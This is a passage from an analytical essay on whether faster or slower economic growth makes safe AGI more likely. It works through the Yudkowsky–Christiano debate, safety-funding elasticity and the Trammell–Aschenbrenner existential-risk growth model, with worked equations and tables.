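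Yudkowsky also argued that the size of the effect didn't matter for his purpose. If the future depends on AI, growth matters most through its effects on AI, and someone deciding whether to help raise growth only needs to know whether those effects are good or bad on balance. This is a fair point, since even a small harm is a reason not to help if nothing outweighs it. But the balance depends on the size of each effect. An effect worth a few days is easy to outweigh, and Christiano needed only one slightly larger benefit of growth that also affects AI. His example was that better education and fewer outside pressures would make people more likely to delay running an AI they had doubts about. Yudkowsky objected that faster growth would also bring them to that decision sooner, with less time to think beforehand.

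## What does not speed up with the economy

If every process in the world ran 1% faster, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. For this reason, Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, doubted that speeding up progress does much good in itself. Growth can change the outcome only if it speeds up some things more than others.

Christiano (2013), in *The value of prosperity*, considered what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. The things people pay for would mostly speed up. Nobody pays for wars, industrial accidents or natural disasters, so these would speed up less or not at all, and fewer of them would happen before technology reached any given stage. This makes growth look good, but he acknowledged two exceptions. Some harms are by-products of things people want, and some things individuals pay for may be bad for society. Yudkowsky would put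 AI capability work among the exceptions.

### More time for something to happen

Wei Dai reached the opposite conclusion from the same principle. In his example, unsafe AGI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, so it takes 100 years without growth. With 5% growth, it arrives when

$$10 \times \frac{e^{0.05T}-1}{0.05} = 1{,}000$$

which gives a T of about 36 years (Dai rounded it to 35). Safety work has reached only 100 of its 2,000 units by then in both worlds, but the slower world has gained 64 years in which something else might happen.

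Suppose that some helpful event, such as a treaty that halts unsafe projects, has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within T years is

$$1 - 0.98^{T}$$

If a helpful event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at some point is 87% over the slower world's 100 years and 52% over the faster world's 36. This gap assumes that the yearly chance doesn't depend on the economy. If the yearly chance started at 2% and grew as fast as the economy, by 5% a year, the faster world would also reach 87%. If it grew half as fast as the economy, the faster world would reach 69%. Dai expected something like this last case, in which growth makes a helpful event more likely each year but not by enough to make up for the lost time.

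The same arithmetic applies to harmful events. If a great-power war has a 0.1% chance of breaking out each year, the chance is 9.5% over 100 years and 3.5% over 36. If we expect harmful events like this but no helpful ones, it is better to get through the dangerous period quickly.

To compare the two effects, suppose the war would ruin humanity's prospects and the helpful event would guarantee that AGI is safe. The chance of a good outcome then depends on how likely AGI is to go well if neither happens.

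| Chance that AGI goes well by default | Good outcome with no growth | Good outcome with 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 50% |
| 50% | 84% | 73% |
| 90% | 89% | 92% |

With these rates, the faster world does better only if AGI has at least an 83% chance of going well by default. This may explain much of the disagreement between Dai and Christiano. People who expect disaster by default want as much time as possible for something to interrupt it, while those who expect things to go fairly well worry more about the interruptions.

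But the 64 extra years come from the example's assumption that AI research grows only as fast as the economy. Under the earlier estimate based on training compute, a decade of growth one percentage point slower delays AGI by about 22 days. That delay makes the helpful event 0.12 percentage points more likely and the war 0.006 points more likely. So, at least for ordinary changes in growth, the extra time is a weak argument either for or against slower growth.

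### Wars, accidents and old age

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano said he thought that ageing, disease, natural disasters and changes of mood don't speed up at all with economic growth. He thought accidents, conflicts and the depletion of resources speed up somewhat, because some of their causes do. For example, a richer country has more traffic and so more chances of a crash, but it can also afford better brakes.

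Ageing destroys expertise, and it does not speed up with the economy. If everything people do becomes 1% more efficient, each person therefore gets 1% more education in a lifetime. Katja Grace's point about researchers handing over half-finished work is a special case of this.

Natural disasters matter much less. In a later exchange, Christiano put the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with aliens below 0.01% a year. Even at 0.01%, the risk would be 1% over 100 years and 0.4% over 36 years. He thought nearly all the danger of permanent harm comes from human activity, and that faster technological progress brings these dangers forward almost as much as it brings forward the means of coping with them. That leaves war, accidents and the loss of expertise to support the case for growth.

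Some changes that could reduce the risk also depend on people ageing, which does not speed up with the economy. Nate Soares expected safety research to need several changes of view, each of which might have to wait for a new generation. The commenter jimrandomh argued that people who grew up with the internet would take over institutions on a fixed schedule whatever the economy did, and he expected them to run those institutions better than the baby boomers had. He also thought this might increase useful research tenfold, though that would not be reassuring if much of it were capability work. James Miller, an economist who also commented, imagined a generation of children with genetically engineered intelligence. They would need about 15 years to grow up, and faster growth makes it more likely that AGI arrives first.

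Yudkowsky asked for a concrete scenario in which more capital or less terrorism leads to safe AGI, given that terrorists were never going to have the best-funded AI laboratory. Christiano found it odd to reduce a general tendency to a single story, but he offered several. In one, a researcher argues that one line of work is safer than another, and better-educated colleagues are more likely to recognise a correct argument. In another, somebody notices a flaw in an approach and changes course. In a third, a government that is not at war has the attention to fund careful research, help AI researchers coordinate, or nationalise AI projects.

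Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, arguing that plenty of rich people and friendly nations already existed and weren't adopting the policies he wanted. He also thought Christiano's forecasts left out the "jaw-dropping stupidity" he saw throughout history. Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) asked whether this was hindsight bias, since decisions that look absurd now may have looked reasonable to the people who made them.

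Yudkowsky's reply is stronger against the argument about judgement than against the one about war. The argument about judgement requires judgement to improve faster than technology, and Christiano gave no evidence that it does. The argument about war doesn't require anyone's judgement to improve. If wars come at a rate that doesn't depend on growth, fewer of them happen before AGI when growth is faster. To rebut this, Yudkowsky would have to show that growth makes wars more frequent, or that a war before AGI doesn't matter.

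Luke_A_Somers gave a plausible reason why it does matter. He argued that a company may be content with AI that carries out limited tasks, but a nation at war is less likely to be. Another commenter, Kawoomba, described a cold war between the United States and China that would slow both economies while speeding up research on technology with military uses. That would be a particularly bad way to slow growth, because it might not delay AGI at all.

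Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, considered what might follow a catastrophe that civilisation survived. AI research might become more military, centralised and short-sighted. But the survivors might also take the risk of extinction more seriously, and it is easier to explain AI risk to a few dictators than to millions of voters. He suspected that most such catastrophes would make things worse on balance.

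### The safety movement and its money

Yudkowsky's own example of something that doesn't grow at the same rate as the economy was the effective altruism movement, which was growing faster. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought this might be the strongest single argument that economic growth was bad. He added that the argument depends on how much the movement's growth responds to economic growth, or its elasticity. He guessed this elasticity was between 0 and 1, and was more confident that it was above 0 than that it was below 1.

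With Dai's numbers, safety work must grow by about 4.5% a year to reach 2,000 units before unsafe AGI arrives if the economy is stagnant, and by about 16% a year if the economy grows by 5% a year. If safety work would grow by 12% a year in a stagnant economy, it would reach 2,000 units in time there. With 5% economic growth, it would do so only if the stronger economy added another 4 points to its growth rate, which requires an elasticity of about 0.8.

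Yudkowsky and Dai both assumed that capability work grew about as fast as the economy. AI spending now grows far faster, so the economy has little effect on when AGI arrives, but it may still have a large effect on how much money safety work gets.

The safety field has grown quickly too. Very few people worked on AI safety in 2013. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on it full time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. That is growth of about 40% a year, though some of it may come from better counting.

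Suppose safety funding keeps growing by 40% a year and AGI is ten years away. If economic growth then falls from 3% to 2%, AGI arrives 22 days later by the compute estimate. If research output is proportional to funding, those extra days add about 2% to all the safety work done before AGI. But slower growth also leaves the economy 9% smaller at the end of the decade, and about 7% smaller on average when each year is weighted by the amount of safety work done in it. If safety funding shrinks in proportion to the economy, the field loses about 7% of its work, which is more than the 2% it gains from the delay.

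Slower growth therefore means that less safety work gets done if the elasticity of safety funding is above a break-even value. The table gives that value for both estimates of the delay and also covers the case in which safety work parallelises badly.

| Parallelisation exponent for safety work | Break-even elasticity if AGI comes 22 days later | Break-even elasticity if AGI comes 62 days later |
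|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.14 |

In three of the four cases, slower growth hurts safety work if safety funding rises and falls with the economy. Slower growth clearly helps only if safety funding is fairly independent of the economy, or if slower growth reduces AI investment much more than everything else.

There is some reason to think safety funding is independent of the economy, since much of it has come from a few very rich people. In 2022, two large sources of this money suffered losses that had little to do with economic growth. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year, although the US economy grew. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable fund, which had quickly become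 another large funder of the field, closed.

A crash in AI shares, however, is the event most likely to delay AGI by a year or more, and it would also take away much of the money for safety. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic, and many safety researchers work for AI companies. A company short of cash might cut its safety team before the teams that bring in revenue, although a government institute with a fixed budget could use the extra time to continue its work.

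In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, Cotton-Barratt gave a more general reason to expect growth to favour safety. He described safety work as a luxury in the short term, whereas work on AI brings in money early. People in a more prosperous society can afford more luxuries, so a larger share of them might fund safety research or go into it. This would push the elasticity above 1, contrary to his guess about the movement. He thought the movement's rapid growth might make it an unusual case, and that the question needed more investigation.

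Cotton-Barratt also suspected that he and Yudkowsky were imagining different people doing the work. Yudkowsky wanted more time to work on the problem himself. Someone whose pace doesn't depend on the economy gets nearly three times as much done in 100 years as in 36. If today's researchers will do a large part of all safety work, more time is valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected far more people to join before AGI arrived, in which case how quickly they join matters more.

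Public concern might also help, but it doesn't seem to grow simply with time, because much of it is a reaction to AI itself. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a year later the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. If people become worried only when they see what AI can do, slower economic growth delays their concern as well as AI.

Once people are worried, governments still need time to pass laws and build expertise, and much of that time doesn't depend on growth. A delay is therefore worth more after the warning signs have appeared than before. If a year of preparation close to AGI is worth two years today, then losing a year now to gain six months later leaves us no better or worse off. By this reasoning, growth in the 1990s may have done very little harm to safety, because hardly anyone would have used the extra years to prepare.

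### Whether slow growth makes people less cooperative

The analysis so far assumes that slower growth affects war and cooperation only by delaying AGI. Slower growth could also change how people behave before AGI arrives, and this effect doesn't shrink when the delay does. Suppose slow growth raises the yearly chance of a great-power war from 0.1% to 0.11% for a decade. That adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of war before AGI, roughly 16 times as much as the 22-day delay adds. If the two events matter equally, this would nearly cancel the 0.12 points that the delay adds to the chance of the helpful event.

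Seven years after Yudkowsky's post appeared, Eli Tyre commented that he wanted people to develop AGI in a society with high trust and little scarcity. He worried that slow enough growth would make society "a lot more bitter and cutthroat".

The best-known case for this view is *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), by the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman. He argued that people judge their standard of living by comparing it with their own past and with other people's. When most people are better off than they used to be, they care less about whether their neighbours are getting ahead of them, and they become more tolerant of minorities and immigrants, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy. When incomes stagnate, people can only compare themselves with others, and not everyone can feel successful that way.

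Friedman's claim is about the rate of growth, which is also the subject of Yudkowsky's question. Christiano has warned against confusing the effects of wealth with the effects of how fast people acquire it. If people cooperate better because they are rich, then two worlds at the same level of development cooperate equally well, however quickly they got there. Friedman says that a rich society can become intolerant when incomes stagnate, so the slower world could be worse even at the same level of wealth.

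His evidence is mostly historical. He connected periods of reform in the United States and Europe with rising incomes, and periods of nativism and reaction with stagnation. He acknowledged that the largest exception was the Great Depression, when Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt and built much of their welfare state, although the same depression helped bring Hitler to power in Germany.

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 developed countries since 1870. It found that the vote for far-right parties rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis. It did not find the same effect after ordinary recessions. This suggests that a sudden crash does more political damage than somewhat slower growth.

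Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti (2004) studied civil war in 41 African countries, using changes in rainfall to identify drops in growth that the fighting hadn't caused. A five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone later disputed the result, arguing that it depended on measuring yearly changes in rainfall instead of its level. Even if the result holds, losing a harvest in a poor farming country is very different from losing a percentage point of growth in a rich one. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and remained peaceful and democratic.

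Simple comparisons between growth and peace can mislead, because war also reduces growth. A study that Peace Science Digest summarises estimated that, without the violent conflicts since 1970, the world would have produced an average of 12% more, and found that civil wars had a larger effect on world growth than wars between states. (Even a 12% shortfall in output would delay AGI by less than a month at the growth rate of training compute, so war is a very poor way to buy time.)

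The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that peace can also slow growth. In *Is the lack of war hurting economic growth?* (Marginal Revolution, 2014), he argues that the mere possibility of war makes governments concentrate on a few basic decisions, such as investing in science or liberalising the economy. He distinguishes this from the claim that fighting or military spending helps an economy. If he is right, some worlds grow fast because their governments feel threatened, and a threatened government might well hurry to build AGI.

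Wars between states may also depend more on who is growing than on how fast the world economy grows. Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that war can result when international constraints stop a state from investing its resources efficiently. A weaker state may then prefer to fight even if it is rising. Their main example is the Second World War. Trade can also increase the danger, because a country that depends on imports may fear losing them, and one that profits from trade can spend the profits on weapons. An extra percentage point of world growth could make war less likely if everyone shares in it, but more likely if it goes mostly to one side or if rivals try to block it.

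Another commenter, Douglas_Reay, worried about poorer countries. Families start having fewer children sooner when growth is faster, so a slow-growing world would have more people, many of them poor and badly educated. He thought such a world might make worse decisions about AI for nationalistic reasons. The commenter knb replied that a poor country was extremely unlikely to build AGI first. Reay agreed, but pointed out that a small rich country with an advanced computer industry might have a large, poor and well-armed neighbour.

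It is unclear whether a less contented society would be more or less cautious about AI. Voters whose pay hasn't risen for a decade may accept more technological risk to get growth back, and have less patience with people who urge caution. They may also resent technology companies and want to restrict them. A boom could make people reckless, or secure enough to wait. Friedman's evidence gives some reason to prefer a growing society, but it comes from disputes over immigration, welfare and democracy, not from decisions about whether to delay a profitable technology.

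### Growth that stops altogether

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill makes a different argument against slow growth in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries that technological progress could stall, because new ideas are getting harder to find and the population may eventually shrink, leaving fewer people to look for them. The world might then be stuck for centuries with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases but without the technology to defend itself against them. A 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years. Risk that accumulates over time in this way is called state risk in growth models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner went further in an early draft of their model, concluding that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

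MacAskill's argument is the mirror case from Dai's example on a much longer timescale. Yudkowsky compared growth of 1% and 4% in worlds where AGI arrives within decades, while the danger MacAskill describes arises when it doesn't arrive for centuries, so his argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky's. MacAskill also recognised that AI might prevent stagnation. The calculations about AI spending make a long stall before AGI look less likely than it did in 2013, though a war or a lasting ban could still cause one.

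*On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a Forethought paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains why such arguments can reach opposite conclusions. It separates ends of humanity that come from outside, such as an asteroid or the sun burning out, from those that come from human development, such as nuclear war or running out of resources. If the end comes from outside on a fixed date, faster progress lets people achieve more before then. If progress itself causes the end, speeding everything up only makes it come sooner, which Ord concludes would be bad.

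Ord thinks we can't say whether faster progress is good, because we know too little about whether humanity's end is more likely to be brought about by progress or to come at a time progress doesn't affect. An end caused by AGI would be the first kind, but some of what might prevent a disaster, or cause a different one first, doesn't speed up with the economy. The timing of an asteroid impact doesn't depend on growth, though research budgets mostly do. War is harder to classify because it depends partly on technology, partly on politics, and perhaps partly on whether people expect next year to be better.

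## Growth models in which faster progress lowers total risk

Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft model addresses part of Ord's question. It implies that faster progress could often make a catastrophe less likely, even if technology itself creates the danger. He later rebuilt the model with Trammell, and in their 2024 working paper they conclude that acceleration raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds enough danger. Yudkowsky argues that speed does add danger, so the model doesn't refute his argument, but it helps in working out how much danger speed would have to add for acceleration to raise total risk.

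### Less time at each level of technology

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. If nothing else affects the hazard rate, the total hazard is

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

and the chance of surviving is e^{−X}. The first integral adds up the hazard year by year, and the second adds it up level by level. Ȧ is the speed of progress, as in Jones's equation. The faster people pass through a level, the less it adds to the total.

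For example, suppose reaching a safe future requires going through 50 years of technological progress with a hazard rate of 2% a year. The total hazard is 1, so the chance of surviving is 37%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance of surviving is 61%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a speed-up like this can look like a mistake at the time, because the yearly risk rises sooner.

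A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought that faster growth would probably stop lowering total risk if the peak of risk were high enough, as it might be with AGI. In the model, a higher peak strengthens the case for faster growth, because it is more important to get through a more dangerous period quickly. The commenter's worry makes sense only if faster growth raises the peak.

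The total hazard can also be infinite, for example if the hazard rate settles at 0.1% a year and never falls. A catastrophe is then certain eventually, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that. So in this simple model, acceleration either improves the odds of survival or leaves them at zero. Stopping progress makes catastrophe certain, which is an extreme form of MacAskill's worry about stagnation. Returning to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help in the long run either. Yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats of the century would presumably end in catastrophe.

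Faster progress lowers total risk in these models only if it leaves technology permanently ahead of its old path. A boom followed by a slump back to that path temporarily exposes people to more advanced and possibly riskier technology, without getting them past it any sooner.

The result also concerns only whether humanity survives indefinitely. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked in a comment on Aschenbrenner's forum post whether the expected number of lives matters more, since humanity might be certain to die out eventually but still have tens of millions of years ahead. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds where humanity survives for a very long time seem dramatically more valuable than any world where catastrophe is inevitable, though he wanted to think more about such cases. Todd's point is a good one, because if the hazard rate climbs to 1% a year and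 stays there, faster progress can bring an already certain extinction centuries closer. The 2024 paper acknowledges that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

### Why risk might fall as people get richer

None of this gives any reason to expect that the hazard rate will ever fall. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a choice between consumption and safety. If society could consume A, it actually consumes

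$$C = A x$$

where x is between 0 and 1. The rest goes to safety, through spending on things like pandemic detection or through bans on profitable but risky products. The hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

with β greater than both α and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent for compute.) Because α is positive, technology gets more dangerous if policy stays the same. Because β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further gains into safety can lower the risk. If β were no greater than α, only consumption falling towards zero could prevent catastrophe, which would destroy civilisation by other means. A β above 1 means diminishing returns to safety efforts.

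An imaginary planner chooses x for the whole world. The planner cares less about the future the further away it is, and values consumption according to

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, each doubling of consumption is worth 29% less than the one before. A poor society gains a lot from more consumption and has less to lose, so at first the planner sets x to 1 and gives up nothing for safety. The hazard rate then rises at α times the growth rate g. Later, people have so much that a little less hardly matters to them, and their future is worth more. The planner starts to cut x, and the growth rate of the hazard eventually approaches

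$$-\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g$$

This is negative only if γ is above 1. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level.

Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. Pollution may follow a similar path, as countries first build dirty factories and later pay to clean them up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs the "existential risk Kuznets curve". It would explain why humanity might be living through a uniquely dangerous period, a claim other writers have often made with little argument.

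To illustrate the curve, they use growth and discount rates of 2%, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, with a hazard rate today of about 0.1% a year. The hazard rate rises for another 25 years and then falls slowly. At the formula's long-run rate of 0.4% a year, it takes more than 170 years to halve. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

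Faster growth also gives people a reason to pay more for safety now, because their future is worth more to them if they expect to be much richer soon. If growth is too slow, a catastrophe is certain even if growth never stops. With the same parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If technology increased by the same amount each year, safety spending would rise too slowly to prevent a catastrophe.

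The wealth effect is plausible. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that standard economic models predict a growing preference for safety over growth and seem consistent with the data. But people can buy safer cars or cleaner air much more easily than they can buy a lower risk of human extinction, because most of that risk depends on what others do.

### Where Yudkowsky's argument fits

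The model so far covers only state risk, which builds up over time. Transition risk comes instead from moving to a new level of technology, for example by switching on an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A single extra exponent, ζ, can represent both. If the hazard rate at level A is δ(A) times the speed of progress to the power ζ, the total hazard is

$$X = \int \delta(A)\,\dot{A}^{\,\zeta-1}\,dA$$

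The −1 appears because faster progress still means less time at each level. With ζ = 0, the risk is pure state risk, and doubling the speed halves the total. With ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time, so the total stays the same. With ζ = 1.5, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2.83 and raises the total by 41%.

Yudkowsky's premises are reasons to think that ζ is above 1 for AGI. To see how far above, let A stand for the level of AI capability, and suppose that progress in capability depends only on the number of researchers, so that Ȧ = N^{λ_c}. The safety work done for each unit of capability was N^{λ_s−λ_c} in the earlier worked example, which is the same as

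$$\dot{A}^{\,\lambda_s/\lambda_c-1}$$

If the danger of each new level is inversely proportional to the safety work that goes with it, the danger per level grows as Ȧ to the power 1 − λ_s/λ_c. That power is the ζ − 1 in the integral, so

$$\zeta = 2-\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_c}$$

| λ for capability | λ for safety | ζ | Effect on total hazard of doubling the speed of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
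| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | +15% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +41% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +100% |

The compute argument works the same way. If the speed comes only from extra compute, with exponents of 0.6 for capability and 0.2 for safety, then ζ is 1.67 and doubling the speed raises the total hazard by 59%. In Grace's case, where every researcher works faster and both fields speed up equally, ζ is exactly 1.

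The size of ζ depends on the assumption that danger is inversely proportional to safety work. If danger were inversely proportional to the square of safety work, exponents of 1 and 0.5 would give a ζ of 2 instead of 1.5. But whether ζ is above or below 1 depends only on which field gains more from growth.

### What the paper does with transition risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for transition risk by adding the speed of progress to their hazard rate:

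$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha}\dot{A}^{\,\zeta}x^{\beta}$$

Without any policy response, they get the same dividing line at ζ = 1. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, however, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard as long as

$$\zeta < 1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}$$

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5, well above every value in the table. Faster progress raises the yearly hazard, and the planner responds by spending more on safety. At ζ = 1.5, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2.83. The planner then cuts consumption by 34%, which removes 56% of that hazard. The yearly hazard ends up 23% higher but lasts half as long, so the total falls by 38%. Without the cut in consumption, the total would rise by 41%.

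It is hard to imagine a government asking its citizens to give up a third of their consumption because AI companies had doubled their pace. The formula also assumes that one sacrifice can protect against many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this holds for some precautions, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every risky biological experiment under way. It doesn't hold for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy. Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour seems more like the laboratory equipment, because developers have to repeat most of the tests for each model.

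Before the planner begins to sacrifice anything, the dividing line is again ζ = 1. That case seems closer to the present situation. The paper cites Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk around 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real sacrifice because it leaves out regulation and general disaster prevention. Even so, the real sacrifice is very far from a third of consumption. If Yudkowsky is right about the exponents, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model implies that faster progress towards AGI is dangerous at today's level of precaution.

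The newest version, from December 2025, addresses this more directly. In a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), it says that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which here means ζ above 1. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That rate could still be well below today's, so the result doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slower progress is safer only in extremely narrow conditions.

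How far below depends on the mix of risks. Let p be the share of the total hazard that comes from transitions at today's speed, and let r be the speed of progress compared with today's. The total hazard is then proportional to

$$\frac{1-p}{r}+p\,r^{\zeta-1}$$

and slowing down a little reduces it if pζ is greater than 1. At ζ = 1.5, more than two-thirds of the hazard has to be transition risk. If the share is 80%, the safest speed is 63% of today's, though going that much slower reduces the total hazard by only 5%. Slowing down lowers transition risk but gives wars and other state risks more time, so most of the benefit cancels out. If AGI's arrival is the only danger, there is nothing to cancel it, and halving the speed lowers the hazard by 29%.

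### Issa Rice's questions

Most of Issa Rice's six questions were about these issues, although the model didn't yet include transition risk in 2019. Alex Holness-Tofts (Alex HT) answered them. He and Ben Snodin also wrote a series of posts on the model that ended with *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*.

Rice asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Over the first hundred years, faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely. Alex HT answered that other parameters would give shorter timescales, but accepted that the long-term benefits never arrive if AI comes first.

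The 2024 simulation has the same feature. Only about a third of its total hazard falls within the next century. If technology jumps ahead ten years today, the risk of catastrophe over the next 30 years rises from about 4.3% to 4.7%, even though the chance of surviving indefinitely improves.

But Alex HT may have conceded too much, because when AGI arrives depends on what people do. If AGI requires technology that the world would otherwise reach in 30 years, a ten-year leap means it arrives in 20 years, and the other risks before then come to about 3.1%. Leaping ahead is therefore safer until AGI arrives. Whether AGI is more likely to go badly because it came sooner depends on ζ, not on the length of the graph.

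Alex HT replied to Wei Dai's argument for more time by saying that the resources spent on safety matter more than the time available for it. A poor and reckless society might waste the extra years. This is a reasonable answer if safety funding rises with wealth. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who argues that safety work makes poor use of extra resources.

Rice also asked about Nick Bostrom's analogy between invention and drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been harmless or mixed blessings, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If each ball has a 1% chance of being black, a hundred draws carry a 63% chance of disaster, whether they take a century or a decade. Faster growth then leaves total risk unchanged, which is the case of ζ = 1. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Bostrom argues for stronger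 states, with more surveillance and global reach, to prevent such a technology from being invented, which means leaving some balls in the urn rather than just drawing them more slowly.

Alex HT answered that in the model ideas aren't dangerous by themselves, only what people make with them. Understanding synthetic biology does no harm, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms might. He added that once people know how to build some kinds of AI, the damage may already be done. The philosopher David Thorstad made a related objection to the first version, which Harris (2023) covers in *Summary*. Thorstad argued that the worst risks come from new technology, not from how much people consume. The rebuilt model addresses this objection better because its hazard rate depends directly on the level of technology and, in the later part, on the speed of progress.

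Rice's last question was why the hazard rate didn't rise with the speed of growth, and he compared it to whether you get wetter walking or running through rain. State risk is like falling rain, where running keeps you drier because you spend less time in it. Bostrom's urn is like drops hanging motionless in the air, where you hit the same number at any speed. Yudkowsky's argument would be more like puddles, which splash you more the faster you run.

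In reply to this objection, Trammell agreed that the real hazard rate also depends on "experiments that might go wrong", and that the model was a simplification. But he thought most of today's hazard came from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. He guessed that if the hazard rate is now 1% a century, stopping growth would lower it only to about 0.8%.

Rice started from Ord's estimate of roughly a 19% chance of existential catastrophe from human causes over the next 100 years. To estimate the risk if growth stopped now, he subtracted the risk from unaligned AI and most of the risk from other new technology, which left between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell pointed out that Ord's figure covers a whole century and that most of it comes from technology that doesn't exist yet. He is right, but that doesn't settle the question in his favour. If today's mix of risks lasted, with 20% of the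 hazard from transitions, slowing down would help only if ζ were above 5. But the total hazard includes everything from now until AGI. On Rice's numbers, transitions account for roughly 79% to 98% of that total, so slowing down would help if ζ were above about 1.27 (at 79%) or 1.02 (at 98%). These numbers are very rough, but the threshold depends heavily on whether most of the danger is still to come.

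### Shulman's criticism

Carl Shulman, who also studies catastrophic risk, objected to the first version's use of a planner. It treats safety policy as a decision that the whole world makes together by weighing consumption against danger. He wrote that this is "assuming away approximately all of the problem".

A planner like that would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so it would have no nuclear arsenals. It would have used the warning from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, to prepare well enough to stop COVID-19. No company or country would take risks with AI out of fear that a rival might get ahead. In reality, even the largest countries contain only a small fraction of the people a catastrophe would harm, and politicians care about their careers. Shulman argued that if people solved these problems, they could have both very low risk and high consumption. If they don't, getting richer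 isn't the main way to lower risk, because fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology at any level of wealth.

A defender of the model replied that impatience is a bigger problem than poor coordination. The United States might pay ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared equally about the rest of the world, and would pay many times more than that if it cared equally about all future generations of its own people. The model includes impatience, so on this view it leaves out only the smaller problem. Shulman answered that caring about the distant future also makes it more tempting to win a race to control it. He also thought the danger to people alive today was enough to justify plenty of safety spending.

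Shulman later developed this last point with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Their chapter, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argues that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on concern for the far future. A forum summary, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, adds that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on strong concern for future generations. If so, impatience explains little of the shortfall, because governments are failing to protect even the people they already represent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite the chapter as an argument that current policy is far from optimal.

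Shulman's criticism seems right about AI, where competition is one of the main reasons to expect too little caution. It doesn't affect the simpler argument about spending less time at each level, because that argument doesn't involve a planner. But the simpler argument doesn't explain why the hazard rate would ever fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise says that the risk eventually falls unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents people from acting on it.

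The hazard rate can fall even if policy is imperfect. With α = 1 and β = 2, it falls if consumption rises by less than 41% each time technology doubles what people could consume, with the rest going to safety. A badly run world might eventually manage this, but it would have to devote a very large part of all further growth to safety, and competing countries would be tempted to leave that to others.

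### Speeding up everything at once

The model represents all technology with a single variable, A. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their basic result applies only to a perfectly balanced acceleration, one that brings forward everything that affects the hazard rate by the same amount. In a revised abstract, they call this a "sector-neutral acceleration". Yudkowsky's premise about parallel work implies that ordinary economic growth isn't balanced in this way.

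The 2019 draft, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt, comes closer to including his premise. It has separate scientists for consumption technology and safety technology, and the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,C^{\varepsilon}H^{-\beta}$$

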